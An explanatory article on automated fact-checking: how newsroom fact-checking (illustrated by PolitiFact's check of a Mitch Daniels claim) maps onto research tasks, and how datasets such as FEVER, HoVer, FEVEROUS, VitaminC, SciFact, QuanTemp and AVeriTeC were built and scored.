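# Automated fact-checking datasets and evaluation campaigns: what they measure and how well they transfer to newsroom use

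## What do fact-checkers do, and how was their work turned into test tasks?

Automated fact-checking uses software to help judge whether public claims are true. It is modelled on the journalism of organisations such as PolitiFact and FactCheck.org in the United States, Full Fact in Britain and Africa Check in several African countries, which check claims made by politicians and campaigners or in viral posts. A claim here is a statement that can be checked against evidence, and a verdict is the label it receives after checking, such as "supported", "refuted" or "mostly false".

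Researchers develop these systems on public datasets of claims with known verdicts and compare them in shared tasks, which are open competitions where every team runs its system on the same hidden test data. A good score places a system ahead of its rivals, but it is hard to judge whether the system would be useful to a fact-checker (a person who checks public claims for a living) without knowing what the job involves.

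### One claim, from speech to verdict

On 11 February 2011, Mitch Daniels, then governor of Indiana and a possible presidential candidate, told a conference of conservative activists that "within a few years" the United States would pay more in interest on its debt than it spent on national security. Six days later, PolitiFact published a check written by Lucas Graves, a media researcher who was working in the newsroom to study it. The check, *Mitch Daniels says interest on debt will soon exceed security spending* (Graves, 2011), laid out the reasoning and the sources.

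Fact-checkers first decide which claims to check. PolitiFact's staff search speeches, transcripts, advertisements and social media, and *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) lists what they ask about each statement they consider: whether it rests on a verifiable fact, could mislead, is significant, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder if it was true. Researchers call the quality of being worth checking "check-worthiness". FactCheck.org looks for statements it suspects are wrong and, according to *Our Process*, its account of its methods, drops any that turn out to be accurate. PolitiFact also publishes "True" verdicts. Neither archive is a representative sample of what politicians say, which limits what researchers can conclude when they use the archives as data.

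The fact-checker then asks the speaker what the claim is based on. Holan (2022) put this step first in *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking*, because even a bad claim usually has some basis. Daniels's office replied that the current defence budget was close to $700 billion and that annual interest would reach $700 billion by the end of the decade. So the governor had compared current defence spending with interest payments about ten years later, without telling the audience.

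The second item on Holan's list is to look for earlier fact-checks, and there was one of a similar claim. Three months before, Senator-elect Rand Paul had said that interest would "approach" defence spending in the next couple of years. Jacobson (2010), in *Rand Paul says that federal interest burden will approach cost of defense*, found that interest would reach 83 percent of defence spending by 2015 and rated the claim Mostly True. Daniels, however, had said "more than" and "national security", which is a broader category. In 2023, former vice-president Mike Pence said interest would overtake defence spending in two years. Official projections by then put the crossover in 2029, and Jacobson (2023), in *Is interest on the federal debt costing more than national defense?*, rated his claim Half True. An earlier check of a similar claim is an excellent source of data and contacts, but its verdict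 may not apply to the new claim.

Graves then checked the evidence, starting with the White House budget, which showed security spending rising from $815 billion in 2010 to $914 billion in 2021 and interest rising from $196 billion to $844 billion. Interest never overtook security spending in those figures, or in the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts, which use a narrower definition of defence. Graves did find that interest would pass defence in 2016 or 2017 if only the Defense Department's budget was counted, and might narrowly pass it by 2021 under a worst-case debt forecast, with federal spending unrestrained and the Bush-era tax cuts made permanent. Two budget analysts, one from a group that campaigns for deficit reduction and one from a budget watchdog, confirmed the main finding. Finding the figures was easier than deciding what should count as "national security" and how long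 "a few years" can last.

At PolitiFact, the writer recommends a verdict and three editors decide it. Louis Jacobson, the organisation's chief correspondent, told the Greek journalism organisation iMEdD in 2026 that one editor edits the piece, two more read it, and the three then discuss the rating while the writer observes. They can vote but usually reach consensus first. PolitiFact now also uses AI for transcription and in an internal system for rating claims. The scale has six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and, for ridiculous falsehoods, Pants on Fire. Editors judge a statement on the information available when the speaker made it. PolitiFact rated Daniels's claim False. A reader could argue for Mostly False, since interest really was about to grow faster than any other category of spending, and PolitiFact reserves that rating for claims that contain an element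 of truth but ignore critical facts.

Readers see the finished fact-check as an article. The Daniels piece explains the calculation, gives the governor's side and ends with the verdict and a list of seven sources, three of them interviews or email exchanges. PolitiFact now adds a short summary of the main points to every fact-check.

The work described so far deals with claims that are already public, but newsrooms also fact-check their own copy before publishing it. FactCheck.org does both. After a writer finishes an article about a politician's claim, a colleague checks every statement in it, word by word. The two jobs require many of the same skills, but the internal checker starts with a draft and can ask its author where each fact came from, and a mistake leads to a correction instead of a public verdict. Most research datasets model only the checking of public claims, so a good score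 on them is at best indirect evidence that a system could vet a newspaper's own articles.

### From newsroom steps to research tasks

Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, presented this work as a problem for computer scientists, which they defined as giving a truth value to a claim in its context, including who said it and when. They preferred a graded scale to a plain true or false, and one of their examples shows why. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, had said that real household disposable income was rising. Income had risen in the latest quarter and between the last two full calendar years, but it had fallen in the latest four quarters compared with the four before. Fact-checkers at the British broadcaster Channel 4 called the claim half true.

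To build a dataset, the two researchers went through 221 statements that Channel 4 and PolitiFact had already checked, and kept 106. They discarded statements about causes (such as whether a law had changed some statistic), statements about the future, statements that did not concern facts, and statements whose verdict depended on material that was not online, such as personal communications. Daniels's claim would probably have been discarded, since it was a prediction and was checked partly through interviews. These exclusions make sense if the aim is a test with objective answers, but they removed more than half of the statements the fact-checkers had checked.

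Vlachos and Riedel also left out the journalists' written analysis, a choice that affected later work. A computer can compare two labels, but nobody could specify the single correct analysis of a claim. The wording of an analysis also gives away the verdict. A fact-checker who writes that a figure has the "handy effect" of excluding low earners has nearly stated the verdict, and a system could pick up the tone without checking anything. Yet the same paper argues that users would trust a verdict only if it came with an analysis like the journalists'.

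The paper discusses simple approaches but reports no system scores. A classifier trained only on the claims would lack the necessary knowledge of the world. A system that looks for a similar claim among old fact-checks can only check claims that have been checked before. Searching a trusted text such as Wikipedia might establish when Crimea became part of Ukraine, but would not help with claims that need a calculation. Vlachos and Riedel instead proposed four stages modelled on the manual process: extract the statements worth checking, construct questions about them, find the answers in relevant sources, and reach a verdict from the answers.

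Later researchers kept the idea of stages and changed the list. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, divided the field into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, and split the last into predicting a verdict and producing a justification. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, described a pipeline for CheckThat!, a long-running series of shared tasks, that also includes the search for earlier fact-checks and, for the first time in 2026, the writing of a full article. Put together, the tasks line up with the newsroom steps like this:

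| Newsroom step | Research task | What the system receives | What it must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a claim | Claim detection | Speeches, debates or posts | The claims worth checking, sometimes ranked |
| Looking for earlier checks | Claim matching | A new claim | Existing fact-checks that cover it |
| Gathering documents and data | Evidence retrieval | A claim | Documents or passages that bear on it |
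| Agreeing a rating | Verdict prediction | A claim, usually with evidence | One label from a fixed list |
| Writing and publishing | Explanation or article writing | A claim, its evidence and its verdict | A justification or a full article |
| Asking the speaker, interviewing experts | No counterpart in either pipeline | | |

Besides the obvious gap of the empty row, testing the stages separately creates a less obvious one. If the organisers give a system the right evidence and ask only for the verdict, they have already made many of the decisions that took up Graves's time. Selecting the table is much of the judging, because interest overtakes security spending within about six years if the evidence is the Pentagon's budget, but not at all in the period covered if it is the White House's broader security total.

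Many datasets also use "supported" and "refuted" where a newspaper would print "true" and "false", and add a third verdict, "not enough evidence", for claims that the evidence found doesn't settle. Guo and colleagues recommend "supported" and "refuted" because systems often don't assess whether the evidence is reliable. They cite limits that Graves, by then a scholar of fact-checking, described in a 2018 factsheet for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Graves expected automatic verdicts to work for a narrow range of simple claims that could be checked against authoritative data, and even then under human supervision. Most of fact-checkers' work required judgement and a sense of context that Graves considered far beyond automated systems. Graves saw software that helps people find and investigate claims as a nearer prospect.

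Part of that forecast was about the technology of 2018, which language models have since changed a great deal. The Daniels case suggests that the part about fact-checkers' work has held up better, because authoritative data existed but someone still had to decide which data answered the question. The hope that automation could assist fact-checkers had some early support. Adair, Stencel and colleagues reported in *The human touch in automated fact-checking* that algorithms saved journalists considerable time during the 2018 US midterm elections by sifting large amounts of online content.

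Much of the research literature was vaguer about its purpose. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) read 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and recorded who was supposed to use the technology, how, and why. The papers commonly omitted some of these details and rarely included evidence that the proposed use was feasible. Interviews with fact-checkers have since supplied some of the missing details, but often after the datasets and their scoring rules were already in place.

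### Datasets, baselines and scores

A dataset for verdict prediction pairs each claim with a human verdict and often with the evidence for it. Researchers score systems by comparing their output with this verdict and evidence, which they call "gold". The 106 claims of 2014 were too few for this to work well. *FEVER* (2018), which introduced a much larger dataset, adds that the journalists' justifications were not machine-readable, which left the task too hard for the methods of the time.

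A dataset's size matters because developers divide it into three parts. They adjust a system on the training set, compare versions on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final measurement, since a system that has seen the answers could score well from memory. For the new article-writing task in CheckThat! 2026, Struß and colleagues provided about 26,000 examples for training, 3,300 for validation and 1,200 for the test. In a shared task, the organisers normally withhold the gold answers to the test set until the teams have submitted their results.

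A score also needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple method that shows how far one can get with little effort. The crudest baseline gives every claim the most common verdict. Suppose a test set has 100 claims, of which 70 are false (gold verdict "refuted") and 30 are true ("supported"). A system that answers "refuted" every time reaches 70% accuracy (the share of claims it gets right) without checking any of them.

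Precision and recall expose the trick because they look at one verdict at a time. Precision is the share of the system's "refuted" answers that are correct: 70 of 100, or 0.70. Recall is the share of the refuted claims that the system found: 70 of 70, or 1. F1 combines them so that a low value on either side drags the result down:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "refuted", F1 is 1.40 / 1.70, or 0.82. For "supported", the system found none of the 30 claims, so recall is 0 and F1 is 0 by convention. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 values, with each verdict counting equally however rare it is, so here it is (0.82 + 0) / 2, or 0.41.

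Suppose a second system assesses each claim and correctly labels 50 of the 70 false claims and 20 of the 30 true ones.

| | Always "refuted" | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for "refuted" | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| F1 for "supported" | 0 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the two. This matters in fact-checking because fact-checkers look for falsehoods, and "refuted" is often the most common verdict. But macro-F1 treats verdicts as unrelated categories, so on PolitiFact's scale, calling Daniels's claim Mostly False or calling it True would each count as one error. Vlachos and Riedel had asked for an ordered scale because the distance between verdicts carries information, and neither accuracy nor macro-F1 measures that distance.

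## How are datasets built from claims written for the purpose?

Vlachos and Riedel ended up with 106 usable claims because they relied on what fact-checkers had already published. Four years later, Vlachos, James Thorne and two colleagues at Amazon had annotators write the claims for *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification). The dataset has 185,445 claims, each with a verdict based on Wikipedia. About three quarters of them also come with the sentences that justify the verdict. Several later datasets adapted this method.

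### Writing and labelling the claims

The researchers took the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages from June 2017. An annotator received a random sentence and used it to write short claims, each stating a single fact about the subject of the page. Claims that only reworded the sentence would have been trivial to check, so the annotator also saw the first sentence of every page that the original sentence linked to. One example in the guidelines combines a sentence listing India's neighbours with the opening line about China to produce the claim that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

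The annotators then altered their claims in six ways. The guidelines show how with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before |
| Swap in something similar | Obama visited France |
| Swap in something different | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner |
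| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London |
| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU |

Most annotators found it hard to negate a claim except by adding "not". The researchers redesigned the interface to discourage this.

Altering a claim does not determine its verdict (the altered claim that Obama has been to France is true, for instance), so every claim went to an annotator who did not know which sentence it came from. The annotator saw the opening sections of the subject's Wikipedia page and the pages it linked to, could add other pages, and marked the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. If nothing in Wikipedia was enough to support or refute it, the FEVER verdict was "not enough info". The guidelines suggested spending no more than two or three minutes on a claim.

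FEVER's annotators also had to be cautious, labelling the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" although most readers would take Wikipedia's description of her as a Colombian singer to refute it. People can hold two citizenships, and the page did not rule out that she was also Canadian.

To see how far the verdicts depended on the annotator, the researchers had five people label the same 7,506 claims and calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts lucky matches:

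kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

FEVER's annotators had a kappa of 0.68. For comparison, if annotators agree on 80% of claims where chance alone would give 40%, kappa is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. Measured against expert annotators who had no suggested time limit, the regular annotators found only 72% of the relevant evidence sentences, although 95% of the sentences they marked were right. Some of the omissions are harmless to a human reader. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most about individual films. But a system that returns one of the unmarked sentences can lose a point.

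### The FEVER score and the 2018 shared task

A system receives only the claim. It has to search Wikipedia, return up to five sentences as evidence and give a verdict. The FEVER score is the share of claims for which it earns a point, and it earns one in two cases:

- the gold verdict is "supported" or "refuted", the system gives the same verdict, and its sentences include at least one complete set of gold evidence
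- the gold verdict is "not enough info" and the system gives the same verdict, with or without evidence

For the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, the gold evidence is a pair of sentences from different pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other calling it the most populous county. A system gets the point if it answers "supported" and returns both sentences, even if it adds three irrelevant ones. It gets nothing if it returns only the sentence about the riots, which leaves half of the claim unchecked, or if it returns both sentences but answers "refuted".

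The scoring rule is stricter than accuracy, but a system can still earn points without searching for evidence. The organisers of the 2018 shared task gave each verdict a third of the 19,998 test claims, so a system that always answered "not enough info" would have scored 33.3%. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*. Their baseline, which searched by word overlap, scored 27.45% (it had scored 31.87% on a different test set in the original paper). Nineteen of the 23 teams beat the baseline, but only 15 beat 33.3%.

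The winning team, UNC-NLP, scored 64.21%. Its system matched keywords in the claim against page titles, used page-view statistics to rank the matching pages, and applied one neural network to select sentences and another to predict the verdict. These 2018 networks were small by later standards, so the score doesn't indicate what current systems can do.

The scoring rule also affected the ranking, because it did not penalise extra evidence sentences. The team from University College London came second with 62.52% because it found 83% of the evidence it needed, although only 22% of the sentences it returned were in the gold evidence. Papelo came fourth with 57.36%. 92% of its sentences were in the gold evidence, but it found only half of the evidence it needed. A fact-checker with little time might well prefer Papelo's output. The rule allowed extra sentences because the gold evidence was incomplete,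 so some of them were probably good.

After the competition, volunteers reviewed 618 claims that at least one system had got wrong. They found 308 new sets of evidence, and 87 claims marked "not enough info" that Wikipedia actually supported or refuted. The organisers had favoured claims that many systems missed, so the annotation error rate across the whole test set is probably lower. Even so, a system that searches more thoroughly than the annotators did will sometimes lose points for correct answers.

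### What the successors changed

More than 87% of FEVER's claims need only one Wikipedia article, while real claims may draw on several sources. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) therefore started from question-and-answer pairs that already required two articles. Workers turned these into claims, then replaced names with descriptions that take another article to decode, so a system has to work out who and what a claim is about before it can check it. One claim begins with the racing driver Patrick Carpentier driving a Ford Fusion. A longer version replaces his name with a description of him as the rookie of the year in the 1997 season of a racing series, and a still longer one describes the Ford as the model of car that another driver, Trevor Bayne, drives.

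This made the search much harder. When Jiang and colleagues retrieved 100 articles per claim by word overlap, they found all the necessary articles for 80% of the claims that required two, but for only 15% of the claims that required four. Their best system, built in 2020 on the language model BERT, found the full evidence and gave the right verdict for 15% of claims, compared with 81% for people.

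HoVer also has only two verdicts, "supported" and "not supported", because the annotators could not reliably tell "refuted" from "not enough info". Suppose a claim mentions a 2010 film that Christian Bale made with an American director, and the evidence names an English director for a film of that year. The evidence contradicts part of the claim, but Bale could have made another film that year. In a check of 100 claims, a new annotator matched the majority verdict 63% of the time with three verdicts and 90% of the time with two.

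*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) kept three verdicts and widened the evidence to whole Wikipedia articles, including tables. Annotators wrote claims from either a table or four consecutive sentences, and about 60% of the evidence sets include table cells. Including tables brings the task a little closer to newsroom work, where fact-checkers usually need a table to check a claim about spending. The baseline, which used the language model RoBERTa, found complete evidence for 29% of the test claims, and both complete evidence and the correct verdict for 18%.

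Aly and colleagues also dropped FEVER's cautious rule. They told annotators to choose "refuted" if the evidence would make them feel misled by the claim, so "Shakira is Canadian" counts as refuted in FEVEROUS and as "not enough info" in FEVER. A system trained on one dataset and tested on the other would lose points for following the labelling convention it was trained on, even though neither label is a mistake.

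In FEVEROUS, annotators' agreement on verdicts was 0.65 overall, but 0.92 for the 42% of claims where they had picked identical evidence. So they disagreed mostly about which evidence to use, and much less about what it meant. Graves had the same difficulty with the Daniels claim, where the verdict depended on which budget table counted as "national security".

Facts also change, and *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) uses Wikipedia's edit history to test whether systems change their verdicts accordingly. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found 107,056 in which the edit had changed a fact. They then wrote claims that one version supports and the other, where possible, refutes. For example, an editor updated worldwide sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the old sentence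 refutes the claim that Prius sold more than 5 million and the new one supports it. The dataset, VitaminC, contains 325,724 claim-sentence pairs made this way and another 163,180 based on FEVER claims, for which annotators invented an edit.

A system that reads the evidence should change its verdict when the evidence changes. ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, did so in only 56% of the contrasting cases when trained on FEVER, and adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%. Newer models may do better. The test is still good, because a system that has memorised a fact can get the verdict on an ordinary FEVER claim right without using the evidence. But VitaminC supplies the evidence sentence, so it does not test search. It also rewards a system for treating whatever sentence it receives as true, including the invented ones, whereas a fact-checker would want to know where the sentence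 came from.

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a dataset based on biomedical research rather than Wikipedia. Annotators took sentences in which one paper cites another and rewrote them as short claims, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Other annotators then judged whether that abstract supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. The paper describes the claims as expert-written, although 15 of the 23 writers were undergraduates in the life sciences.

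Wadden and colleagues call SciFact's claims "natural", in contrast to FEVER's "synthetic" ones, but the description fits only the supported claims, which are based on things scientists wrote. Scientists mostly cite papers that back up what they are saying, so a language-processing expert created the refuted claims by negating existing ones. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) notes that most datasets get their false claims this way, and contrasts them with HealthVer, a COVID-19 dataset whose false claims came from real-world sources and are harder to check.

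In SciFact, "supported" means that one abstract supports the claim. Deciding whether the claim is true would take a systematic review by a team of experts. No claim in the dataset has both supporting and refuting abstracts, but when Wadden and colleagues tried their system on claims about the coronavirus, it found papers of both kinds for the claim that the virus cannot thrive in warmer climates.

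| Dataset | Size | Where the evidence comes from | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (2018) | 185,445 claims | Opening sections of Wikipedia pages | 0.68 |
| HoVer (2020) | 26,171 claims | Two to four Wikipedia articles per claim | 0.63 |
| SciFact (2020) | 1,409 claims | 5,183 research abstracts | 0.75 |
| FEVEROUS (2021) | 87,026 claims | Text and tables from whole Wikipedia articles | 0.65 |
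| VitaminC (2021) | 488,904 claim–sentence pairs | Wikipedia sentences before and after an edit | 0.71 |

The agreement figures are not directly comparable because the annotators did different tasks. Annotators for FEVER and FEVEROUS had to find the evidence themselves, while those for HoVer, SciFact and VitaminC received it. SciFact's higher agreement therefore does not show that scientific claims are easier to judge than the Wikipedia claims in FEVEROUS.

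### The argument over written claims

The main argument for writing claims is that their evidence costs less to mark. Aly and colleagues point out that marking every relevant passage for a real political claim can be prohibitively expensive. Datasets of published fact-checks therefore tend to leave the evidence out, use whatever a search engine returns, or copy it from the fact-check. Someone who checks a one-sentence claim against Wikipedia alone can mark the evidence in minutes, and the FEVER score cannot be calculated without marked evidence.

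Dataset size also mattered, at least in 2018. The stronger of the two models that the FEVER researchers compared gave unstable results with fewer than 6,000 training examples, and Vlachos and Riedel's dataset had 106. Training on FEVER could also help with other subjects. Wadden and colleagues found that training a RoBERTa model on FEVER before SciFact raised its accuracy on SciFact verdicts from 76% to 82% when it had the right evidence. The argument for large training sets is now somewhat weaker, because researchers have been moving from classifiers trained on such data to language models that are given instructions instead, according to *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025).

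Today, control over difficulty is a better argument for writing claims. Guo and colleagues give it as the reason for creating claims artificially, and Zerong and colleagues add control over the balance of verdicts and the kind of reasoning. HoVer's writers extended claims based on two articles to cover three and four, so a developer can see how many articles a claim can require before the search fails. Newspaper archives don't contain politicians' claims in graded versions like these.

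One objection to these datasets is that nobody made their claims in public. One FEVER claim is that the singer Adrienne Bailon is an accountant. It has no speaker to ask for a source and no audience to mislead, and it would fail most of the questions PolitiFact's staff ask when deciding whether to check a claim. Datasets like these therefore cannot test whether a system picks the right claims to check or understands what a speaker meant.

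The answer is also usually in Wikipedia, because the claim came from there. About a quarter of FEVER's claims are exceptions, with the verdict "not enough info". For the rest, the developer knows that the evidence exists, which collection holds it and that the collection is treated as correct. FEVER's guidelines also required each claim to name its subject, which is help that Graves did not have with "national security". The name often leads straight to the right page, and the 2018 winners used this by matching claims to page titles.

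The false claims are a more serious problem. FEVER's annotators made claims false by negating them or replacing part of them, so the results are usually simply wrong. These changes can also leave traces in the wording that let a model guess the verdict without evidence. Public falsehoods often consist of true facts arranged to mislead. Daniels's office, for example, had sound figures for current defence spending and for interest at the end of the decade, but its mistake was to compare them. Aly and colleagues concede that FEVEROUS ignores this kind of cherry-picking.

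These objections cast more doubt on high scores than on low ones. A system that cannot find and compare two sentences in Wikipedia is unlikely to manage claims about the federal budget. A high score shows that a system can search and read a trusted reference work, which was the easier part of what Graves did.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on FEVER. Zerong and colleagues reviewed 198 studies published between January 2022 and March 2025 and found 65 that created new datasets, with Wikipedia as a major source. One of these, XFEVER, translates FEVER's claims and evidence into five languages, and others, such as FeverFact, generate more claims automatically. *CFEVER* (2024) introduced a Chinese dataset of the same type as FEVER. FEVER's scoring rule is used more widely than its claims. Zerong and colleagues list AVeriTeC, which uses real claims, among the datasets that require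 both a correct verdict and adequate evidence.

Researchers also use the successors to test systems based on language models. *ClaimPKG* (2025) uses HoVer and FEVEROUS to test a system that includes a small specialised language model. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) credits SciFact with establishing the benchmark for checking scientific claims against research papers. It also describes SciFact-Open, a later version that requires systems to search a much broader literature.

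However, an evaluation that uses a well-known dataset may not test the dataset's original task. *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (2024) tested a system on HoVer and part of FEVEROUS, following what it describes as existing practice. The researchers supplied the gold evidence, so the system did not have to search across several articles, which was the main point of HoVer. They also left out the FEVEROUS claims that depend on tables, although FEVEROUS was built mainly to test the use of tables.

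## How are datasets built from published fact-checks?

Unlike FEVER's claims, the claims in fact-checkers' archives were made in public, and a journalist thought they were worth checking. Each one also has a published verdict. But the evidence is spread through an article written for human readers, some of it came from phone calls, and organisations use different rating scales. To test systems on these claims, researchers have to attach evidence without revealing the verdict, and the main datasets differ mostly in how they do this.

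### Collecting the articles

The older method is scraping, in which a program copies the claim, the verdict and the text from each page of a fact-checker's website. Sites lay out their pages differently, so researchers have to adapt the program to each one.

ClaimReview saves part of this work. It is markup that fact-checkers add to a web article so that software can identify the claim, its source and the verdict. A small group that included Glenn Kessler of The Washington Post developed the idea in 2015, and fact-checkers have since tagged more than 250,000 articles, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2025). Google collects the tagged fact-checks, which people can search in Fact Check Explorer. Programs can run the same searches through the claim search interface described in Google's *Fact Check Tools API*.

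In practice researchers often need both methods. Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, collected 5,170 French claims and 3,555 German ones. They queried Google's interface for each publisher and language to get each claim, its date, its rating and a link, then wrote a separate scraper for each organisation's website to get the articles. The ratings ranged from plain true or false to numerical scales and free text, so they used a lookup table and text patterns to convert them into four labels: true, false, partially true and other. Four labels cannot distinguish all six of PolitiFact's ratings, so a dataset made this way loses some of the detail in the fact-checkers' ratings.

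### What Google changed in 2025

On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop displaying ClaimReview in its search results. Until then, a fact-check could appear there with the claim and the fact-checker's conclusion. Full Fact complained in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that fact-checks now appeared as generic results without the conclusion, and that fact-checkers had received no warning. Google cited low use and told Poynter that its tests had shown no effect on traffic to the articles.

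Researchers can still get the data after the change. Google said in its announcement that the change affects only the display in Search, not other uses of the markup. The claim search interface is a separate service, and its documentation is still online. Researchers can also download Data Commons' *Fact Checks*, which includes an open research dataset and a feed of ClaimReview markup created with Google's tools.

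The longer-term supply of tagged articles is less certain, because a more visible search result was one of the rewards for tagging. In September 2025, Google also removed ClaimReview from the tools that publishers use to test their markup, which makes mistakes easier to miss. Bill Adair of Duke University, who wrote PolitiFact's principles, urged fact-checkers to keep tagging so that technology companies would not be the only ones with a database of fact-checks. Some hope that chatbots will use the tags. *Mastering automated fact-checking*, Eurovision News Spotlight's guide for journalists, cites visibility to AI assistants as a reason to adopt ClaimReview.

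The number of new fact-checks was already falling before Google's announcement. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025), an annual count by the Duke Reporters' Lab, found about 40,500 articles tagged with ClaimReview in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reported that 10 fact-checking projects started in 2025 while more than 30 stopped, and counted 437 active projects in June 2026. The archives are still growing, but probably more slowly. If organisations stop tagging, researchers will have to go back to finding and scraping each site's articles themselves.

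### Attaching evidence to the claims

LIAR, which William Wang published in 2017, contains 12,836 short statements with their PolitiFact ratings, but no evidence to check the statements against. A system trained on it can still learn which speakers and phrases tend to go with a false rating. An extension called LIAR-Plus added justifications from PolitiFact's articles, but these reveal the verdict.

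MultiFC (2019) contains about 36,000 claims from many fact-checking sites, and its developers later attached web search results to each claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) points out that some of these results date from after the claim and some are fact-checks. Both are forms of leakage, meaning they give a system information that would not exist when a new claim is checked. The results may also fail to settle the claim, because the developers collected them automatically.

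WatClaimCheck (2022) contains about 34,000 claims, along with the documents that the fact-checkers cited. These documents are far more likely to be relevant than a page of search results. However, a system that receives them does not have to search for evidence, and the fact-checker has already settled part of the question by choosing them, as with the choice of budget table for the Daniels claim. The documents also omit anything the fact-checker learned only from interviews.

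QuanTemp (2024) contains about 15,500 claims that involve quantities or dates. V and colleagues give the example of a claim that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by addressing a rally in Howrah on 6 April 2021. The rules forbid campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, but the part of Howrah where Modi spoke voted on 10 April, so the rally was legal. A search for the words of the claim could easily miss both the 48-hour rule and the date of the vote, because the claim mentions neither.

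QuanTemp removed fact-checking sites from its search results but allowed pages published after the claim. V and colleagues corrected this in a new version, QuanTemp++, by limiting searches to pages published before the claim. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, read each published fact-check and use it to write about seven search queries per claim. These queries found better evidence than searching for the claim alone would have, but they depend on hindsight, because a new claim has no published fact-check yet. The collection is therefore richer in useful documents than one a system would find by itself.

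| Dataset | Claims | Evidence supplied | Excludes fact-checks? | Excludes later pages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 12,836 | None | – | – |
| MultiFC | About 36,000 | Search results | No | No |
| WatClaimCheck | About 34,000 | Documents cited by fact-checkers | Yes | Yes |
| QuanTemp | About 15,500 | Search results | Yes | No |
| QuanTemp++ | About 15,500 | Search results, using queries based on the fact-checks | Yes | Yes |

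### Rebuilding a fact-check: AVeriTeC

None of these datasets records how the evidence leads to the verdict. For *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) paid annotators from the data company Appen to reconstruct that reasoning. They gathered 8,000 fact-check articles through Google's claim search interface, discarded 537 duplicates and 802 articles that were offline or behind a paywall, and gave the rest to the annotators. Up to five people worked on each claim, and nobody saw the same claim twice. The annotators did not need to be journalists, because they were converting a finished investigation into a form that a computer can use.

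AVeriTeC includes a claim by the US congressman Morgan Griffith, which it dates to 2 November 2020: "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years."

An annotator first extracts the claim from the article and rewrites it to make sense on its own. Griffith's claim already names the country, but the annotator has to add it to a claim such as "we have 21 million unemployed." The annotator also records the speaker, date, publisher and place. At this stage the researchers dropped predictions, personal opinions and claims that depend on an image or video.

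Rewriting a claim cannot supply everything a fact-checker knows. Schlichtkrull and colleagues mention the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks, which is hard to understand without knowing that the people making it believed that manufacturing the vaccines required a chemical from sharks. AVeriTeC records who made each claim, so a system can look for the speaker's reasons, but it may not find them.

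A second annotator reads the fact-check, breaks its reasoning into questions and answers them from the web. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, give the questions for Griffith's claim, shortened here:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What were total US greenhouse gas emissions in 2007? | 7,371 million metric tons |
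| When did they drop? | They were 6,472.3 million metric tons in 2017 |
| Did they rise after 2017? | Yes, carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018 |

The best sources for the answers are the documents the fact-check links to. If those don't contain an answer, the annotator can use a search engine restricted to pages older than the claim. The annotator cannot use the fact-check itself as evidence. The annotator then chooses a provisional verdict, which can differ from the fact-checker's.

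The date limit is approximate. If annotators could not date a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which could be several days later. Google also sometimes misjudges the age of a page. The limit also lets in older fact-checks by other organisations. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the answers in the validation set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already covered the claim. Journalists normally look for earlier checks too, but a system that finds one can copy its conclusion.

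Next, a third annotator, who has not seen the fact-check, uses only the questions and answers to choose a verdict of "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", and writes a short justification. AVeriTeC uses the last label for claims on which sources disagree and for claims that are technically true but leave out important context. Griffith's claim received this label. Emissions fell by 12% between 2007 and 2017, which supported his claim, but the latest figure in the evidence showed a rise.

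If the second and third annotators choose the same verdict, the claim enters the dataset. If they disagree, two new people repeat the questions and the verdict. If those two also disagree, the researchers discard the claim. About a quarter of the claims in the finished dataset needed the second round.

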